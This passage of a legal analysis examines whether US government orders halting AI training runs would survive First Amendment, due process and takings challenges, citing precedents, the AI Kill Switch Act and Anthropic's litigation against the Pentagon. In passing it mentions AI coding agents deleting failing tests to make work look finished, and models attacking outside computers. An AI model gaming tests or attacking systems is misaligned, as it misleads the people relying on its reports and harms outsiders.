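The Court limited *Arcara*, however, by saying that First Amendment scrutiny still applies when a law aimed at something other than expression inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Its example was a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, which it had struck down in 1983. The state exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, so only the largest newspapers paid. A company that saw itself as a publisher would see a similarity in a law that covered only models costing more than $100 million to develop. The government could answer that its threshold is based on danger, because the models that use the most computing tend to be the most capable.

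Courts have reached different results in other cases about the inputs to speech. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the State Department refuse a man permission to visit Cuba, although he wanted to go to inform himself. Salib cites the case to show that the government may restrict information-gathering through ordinary, reasonable laws. Yet in 2012 the Seventh Circuit blocked Illinois from prosecuting a civil liberties group for recording police officers in public, reasoning that banning a recording also suppresses the speech that would follow from it. Training resembles recording if a model is an encoding of speech, as Paradis argues, but it looks more like travel or building a printing press if a model is a machine for producing new sentences.

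The government's stated reason would matter more than any of these comparisons. An order that stopped every run above a certain amount of computing would set no rule about what a model may express. Paradis would still apply strict scrutiny, likening a limit on a model's size to a limit on the resolution of an image. But the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to New York City's volume controls at the Central Park bandshell, and a computing limit seems closer to a volume control.

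Officials would have more trouble defending a halt if they ordered it because the finished model might explain how to make a nerve agent, since that reason depends on the content of the model's answers. Many safety rules would have this problem. Salib thinks effective rules must let developers train a model until it can produce outputs, and then attach consequences to dangerous outputs. Mark and Scher regard most safety testing as an attempt to control conduct, but they concede that a judge might treat text-based tests as restrictions on content.

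### Whether a halt is a prior restraint

Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for attacking local officials. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government won a rare victory in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

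Courts are somewhat more lenient toward licensing. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court struck the system down but explained how a state could run a lawful one. The censor must decide quickly, go promptly to court, and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for AI could meet these conditions, but they warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, a moratorium on development would come dangerously close to the kind of outright ban that the Court rejected in *Near*.

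A company ordered to halt partway through a training run has no finished model to publish. This helps the government, because a prior restraint is normally an order forbidding particular communications before they occur. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the government had not imposed a prior restraint when it seized a convicted pornography dealer's shops and stock, since he remained free to sell other material. A developer under a halt order could likewise publish its research, its code and the outputs of its older models. It could also release the partly trained weights, unless the order covered saved copies of them.

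But having nothing ready to publish can't settle the question. If officials stopped a film halfway through shooting because they disliked the script, a judge would surely call that a prior restraint, even though the film wasn't ready to show. If they stopped it because the set was about to collapse, the First Amendment would hardly come up. Halting a training run because of the model's hacking would be like stopping work on the unsafe set, while halting it because of what the model might tell its users would be closer to censoring the script.

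Many halts would resemble licensing more than a ban, because the company could resume once it had satisfied a regulator. In that case the AI Kill Switch Act would have a weakness, since it would keep an order in force while the company asked the department to reconsider, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to go to a judge. *Freedman*'s safeguards matter less if the order has nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city did not have to provide them when requiring permits for large gatherings in its parks.

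The nonprofits suing in California want an injunction banning deployment, which would cover models that the companies had finished and wanted to offer to the public. This poses a particular difficulty for the nonprofits because an injunction is the textbook form of prior restraint.

### Whether the government could justify a halt

If a halt counted as a classic prior restraint, the government would need a kind of evidence it rarely has. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and later judges and lawyers have treated that phrase as the test. A forecast of what a half-trained model will be able to do in three months does not show immediate damage, and few forecasters would say that damage was certain.

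*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps the government much more. An American group wanted to teach two foreign organizations, officially listed as terrorist groups, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made that a crime. The Court agreed that the statute restricted speech based on its content but upheld it. It accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help could free resources for violence, and did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher conclude that future and uncertain harms can justify a restriction on AI. They expect judges to find biological weapons a more convincing example than loss of control over an AI system, which may seem too abstract.

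Defenders of a halt may be relying too heavily on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. That case concerned a ban on giving help directly to foreign terrorist groups, which Congress had supported with findings of fact. The Court expressly declined to say that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organizations. An official who stops an American company based on a forecast would deserve less deference.

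Intermediate scrutiny would be easier to satisfy. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as sufficiently important interests, and preventing a catastrophe matters more than either. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices unanimously upheld the law, relying partly on the government's predictions about how China might use Americans' data.

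When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they could say that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government now has better evidence, because the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. A regulator who waits until release may act too late. But OpenAI could argue that isolating its tests better would have prevented the break-in without stopping any training. That argument would be strong under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to choose a less restrictive measure if one would work, and weaker under intermediate scrutiny.

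OpenAI's voluntary pause in training also helps the government's case a little, because it suggests that a developer can stop for safety reasons without being ruined. It doesn't show that another company's run is dangerous. The June 2026 export directive would be a poor precedent here because the government gave no detailed public reason for it, and a judge needs a description of the danger to weigh it.

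### Three hypothetical halts

Suppose the government stops a company's training run for a general language model because earlier versions attacked other people's computers. A court would probably assume that the First Amendment applies, use intermediate scrutiny, and uphold a short halt if the evidence concerned that company's systems. The result might well change if officials instead feared that the model would give users instructions for making weapons. Strict scrutiny would then be likely, and the company would have a good argument that the halt was badly timed. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a halt could prevent the work that would make the model safer. A judge would want to know why the government couldn't let the run finish and control the release instead.

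The government could more easily defend halting the training of a model that predicts how proteins fold. Paradis leaves such models out of his argument, assuming that they get whatever protection scientific data gets. The predictions may get some protection, because scientists read them and use them in their work, and the Supreme Court has treated facts as a starting point for speech. But the developer isn't arranging other people's writing or expressing a point of view. If officials had evidence that the model would help someone design a toxin, they could defend the halt as a limit on a laboratory tool. They would probably win under intermediate scrutiny, and perhaps under *Holder* if a judge applied the stricter test.

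The government would almost certainly lose if it stopped a run because officials disliked the model's politics. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that the ban on viewpoint discrimination applies to restrictions on AI because a model's human listeners have rights, even though the model does not. The company might not need to prove that weights are speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a city may punish someone who burns a flag under a general ban on outdoor fires, but not under a law against dishonoring the flag. *Arcara* would not help the government either. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately in that case that using a nuisance law as a pretext to close a bookstore over its books would clearly raise First Amendment concerns.

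A company would have difficulty proving a retaliatory motive, since officials are unlikely to state one in the order. Such proof is possible, however, because Anthropic has already won a finding that the government retaliated against it. A company would look for hostile public statements, or for a competitor with the same safety record whose training run the government had not halted.

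## Whether a halt would deny due process or take property

A company that lost on free speech could still invoke the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and payment for property taken for public use. Neither guarantee gives a developer a right to finish a training run. If the company wins, a due process claim usually gets it notice and a hearing, and a takings claim gets it money.

### When a developer has something to lose

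Procedural due process protects only what a company already has. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to rehire a teacher whose one-year contract had ended. The Supreme Court held that his hope of being rehired was not property, because he had no claim to the job under existing law. A developer has a stronger case than the teacher because it owns its chips or has a contract to use them, and it owns the weights its engineers have saved.

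It is less clear whether developers have a protected right to continue training. They currently need no federal licence, so an order to stop would take away a lawful use of their property, and they could claim a protected interest from the first day of a run. Under a licensing system, the interest would probably begin when the regulator approved the run. Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about such a system "negligible", but they advise regulators to define what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. They analyze the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but a federal order would fall under the Fifth, where courts apply much the same procedural test.

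A developer that started a run without waiting for clearance would probably still have due process rights. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a company with Chinese owners had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon without first seeking the government's approval. President Obama ordered it to sell, and the government argued that the company had knowingly risked such an order. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the company was still entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it.

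Companies would have a much weaker claim to a hearing if Congress imposed a pause on everyone. Since a 1915 case about a 40 percent increase in Denver's property valuations, courts have not required individual hearings for general rules. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a developer could probably demand a hearing only if an official had to decide whether its run was "advanced".

### Whether the government can act before a hearing

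Courts decide how much process the government owes by weighing the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. In that case, the Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because he could answer in writing first and would get back pay if he later won.

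A halted developer can usually resume from its saved weights, but it cannot recover the weeks it lost to a competitor. The risk of error is also high, because officials may misread the company's test results. Even a two-day exchange of letters might catch a bad mistake. But the government has a very strong interest in speed if the model is attacking other computers, and a much weaker one if officials fear what the model may be able to do in three months. Officials might also worry that a company with advance notice would copy the weights to another country.

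The best precedent for ordering a halt before holding a hearing is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). A federal statute required inspectors to order an immediate stop to surface mining that broke the rules and endangered the public or threatened imminent environmental harm. A lower court had found the criteria too subjective and ruled that five days was too long for a mine operator to wait for a decision on temporary relief. The Supreme Court rejected both objections, reasoning that the government may act before a hearing when public safety requires it, as long as a prompt hearing follows.

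*Hodel* is a fairly good precedent for a halt order issued after a real incident but a poor one for an order based on a forecast, because the mining inspectors in that case had visited the site and found a violation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's timetable

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company has 48 hours after an order to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as refusal. The petition doesn't suspend the order. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days.

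The five days match the period in *Hodel*, and counting silence as refusal at least lets the company go to court if the department doesn't answer in time. But the mining statute also let operators get a full hearing before an administrative judge, and an order to stop mining lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at the site. The Kill Switch Act provides no hearing on the order itself and sets no expiry date. It requires the Secretary to report the reasons for an order to Congress, but not to give the company the evidence. A judge might require the Secretary to share the evidence anyway, as in *Ralls*, but it would be simpler for Congress to add that requirement to the bill.

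Court review may also come too late to save a run. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, shows how long an urgent case can take. Anthropic asked for an emergency suspension of the Pentagon's action on 11 March 2026. The judges refused it on 8 April and ruled on the merits on 25 September, even though they had expedited the case. Four weeks is almost a third of a three-month run, and a model might be out of date after a six-month wait for a final ruling.

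The government must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the penalty of up to $20 million a day, so a company would get a fuller hearing over the fine than over the halt. A company that defied the order for 60 days could be fined $1.2 billion. The Supreme Court has objected since *Ex parte Young* (1908) to penalties so heavy that nobody dares to test a law in court, but that objection is weak here because a company can obey the order and sue. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar challenge by General Electric to the Environmental Protection Agency's cleanup orders. GE had a protection that the bill lacks, however, because a judge rather than the agency would have decided on any fine.

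### The objection that the triggers are vague

Due process also requires laws to be clear enough that people know what is forbidden and officials cannot enforce them arbitrarily. Parts of the Kill Switch Act are precise, such as the thresholds for deaths and economic damage, but its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is vague. It covers the pursuit of any unintended goal outside testing, "including" misbehavior in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context". Read literally, the definition applies even when an AI coding agent deletes a failing test to make a program look finished, as such agents sometimes do.

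The government has a good reply to the complaint about fair notice, which is that the bill punishes a company for defying an order, not for the incident that led to it, and by then the company knows what it has to do. Courts are also more tolerant of vague wording in business regulation, as the Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), because companies can consult lawyers and ask regulators what a rule means.

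Companies would have a stronger objection in arbitrary enforcement. If nearly every large model meets the definition at some point, the Secretary can choose which developer to stop. The bill's reporting duty also raises a fair notice problem that the halt order does not. Companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident, then report it within 15 days of learning of it or risk a fine of up to $2 million a day. The bill reduces this problem by excusing minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would face a stricter test, because violations that depend on its definition of superintelligence can lead to prison.

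### Anthropic v. Department of War

Courts have not yet reviewed an order to stop a training run, but they have reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and disagree about it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

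In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, a combination that counts as a loss of liberty. She then applied the *Mathews* factors. Anthropic had known that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit. The Pentagon's main fear was that Anthropic would disable Claude during a military operation. The company could not reach models running on the Pentagon's systems, and it could have explained this in advance. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before the affected party can respond, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but the government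 had shown no urgency.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Her order shows the kind of evidence a developer would need to prove that a halt was a pretext. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Pretext would be much harder to prove if officials kept quiet in public and wrote down their reasons before announcing a halt.

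Lin blocked the government's actions and set the designation aside. The government had already appealed her March preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel of that court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair chance to contest the decision. The statute expressly lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.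 Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, but only on the meaning of "supply chain risk", which she would have limited to deliberate subversion, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. So none of the three judges endorsed the constitutional claims. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

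In an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that judges should not treat these disputes as constitutional cases. Lee doubts that Anthropic lost anything, since its valuation rose sharply after the ban, and he thinks procurement statutes already protect contractors. But he also finds the D.C. Circuit's reliance on the urgent procedure suspect. Lin had already given little weight to Anthropic's growth after March, because her injunction had been protecting the company.

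Procurement cases can't settle how much process the government owes a halted developer. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and its designation did not restrict what Anthropic could train. A halt would restrict what a company does with its own machines, so the company would not need Lin's argument about reputation. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost property, which would be the main question in a halt case. But the government might have better evidence of an emergency, especially after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

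The Washington decision would matter more than Lin's for the Kill Switch Act, because the bill sends appeals to the same court, the D.C. Circuit. When that court refused the emergency suspension in April, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. But in August 2026 it ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, advance notice and the unclassified evidence before listing it as a Chinese military company. The court still left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. A developer could likewise win its due process claim and remain under the halt until the department had held a proper hearing.

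### When a halt would be a taking

Legal scholars have written little about whether stopping an AI training run could be a taking. Mark and Scher, for example, cover speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection, but include no chapter on takings. Arguments on the question therefore have to rely on analogies to cases about raisins, beach houses, pesticides and gold mines.

The government almost always has to pay when it takes possession of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program meant to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. *Horne* would strongly support a developer's claim for compensation if officials seized its chips or copied its weights for their own use.

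An ordinary halt only restricts how the company uses what it owns. Courts usually judge such restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). In that case, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Court considered the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. It found no taking because the owner could still run the terminal profitably.

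A company would prefer to rely on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the state had banned building on two beachfront lots that David Lucas had bought for $975,000. The Court held that a rule that destroys all the economic value of land is a taking, unless existing law, such as the law of nuisance, already forbade the use. But it added that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, which weakens a takings claim over model weights. Because of the nuisance exception, a court that accepted the California nonprofits' argument that frontier development is a public nuisance would probably also reject a claim for compensation.

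Temporary bans rarely count as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they studied pollution. The landowners argued that the ban had removed all the value of their land for that period. The Court refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. It held that courts should judge temporary bans under the *Penn Central* test, but it did not apply that test because the landowners had argued only that such a ban is automatically a taking.

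The closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), which concerned a 1942 order that closed most American gold mines for almost three years. The Court found no taking, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. Justice John Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure was a temporary taking. The majority relied heavily on the war, so the case would help the government less in peacetime.

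Inspections raise a separate problem because weights are valuable partly as trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking of data submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not of data submitted after Congress changed the rules. The Kill Switch Act would let inspectors check that a company had obeyed, but it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws.

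*Monsanto* also suggests that Congress could weaken later claims by announcing before a run begins that the government may stop it. *Horne* limits this tactic. The government argued there that growers had accepted the program by choosing to sell raisins, but the Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can condition on giving up a constitutional protection.

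### A hypothetical $500 million run

Suppose a company budgets $500 million for computing on a 100-day training run, or $5 million a day, and the government stops the run on day 50. The company has spent $250 million. It can move the computers to other work that recovers 80 percent of their daily cost, and it could sell the half-trained weights for $50 million. These figures are invented, and the price of the weights is especially uncertain.

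During a 60-day pause, the computers cost the company $300 million and using them for other work brings in $240 million, so the company loses $60 million, or 12 percent of the run's budget. It would almost certainly get no compensation under *Tahoe-Sierra* and *Penn Central*. If the computers had no other use, the loss would be $300 million and the claim would be stronger, though still weak, because 60 days is much shorter than the 32-month moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

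If the halt is permanent, the company loses the $250 million it has spent, less the $50 million its weights are worth. It loses another $50 million by putting its machines to less profitable use for the remaining 50 days. The total is $250 million, or half the run's budget. The company would compare that loss with the run, while the government would compare it with the whole business. If the business is worth $100 billion, the loss is 0.25% of its value. The company's best argument would be that officials had approved the run and then ended it without new evidence of danger. Unless that happened, I would expect the government to win, because the company keeps its machines and weights.

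**A permanent end with the weights destroyed.** The loss rises to $300 million, and the company has its strongest claim because it no longer has the property. But the government doesn't always have to pay for what it destroys. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedar trees without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that was killing apple orchards. Officials would make the same argument about dangerous weights, and they would need good evidence. Their argument would be weaker if they could have locked the weights away, as the Kill Switch Act would require, instead of destroying them, as under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Even if the company won, it might receive $50 million for weights that had cost $250 million to produce, because compensation normally depends on market value rather than cost.

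### Why the usual remedy is payment

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property as long as it pays. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not block a taking when the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. Owners usually have one against the federal government because they can sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer would therefore have to stop training and seek compensation later. The gold mining companies did not get a final ruling on a 1942 order until 1958, when they lost.

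A takings claim is also hard to combine with the argument that no statute authorizes a halt, because courts traditionally award compensation only for actions that officials had authority to take. They expect owners to seek an injunction against unauthorized ones. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the claims court, loosened the rule on compensation in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024). It let landlords seek compensation for the federal eviction moratorium during the pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had found that the moratorium probably exceeded the health agency's powers. If the government unlawfully halted a training run, the developer might therefore be able to get the order lifted and also seek compensation for the lost time.
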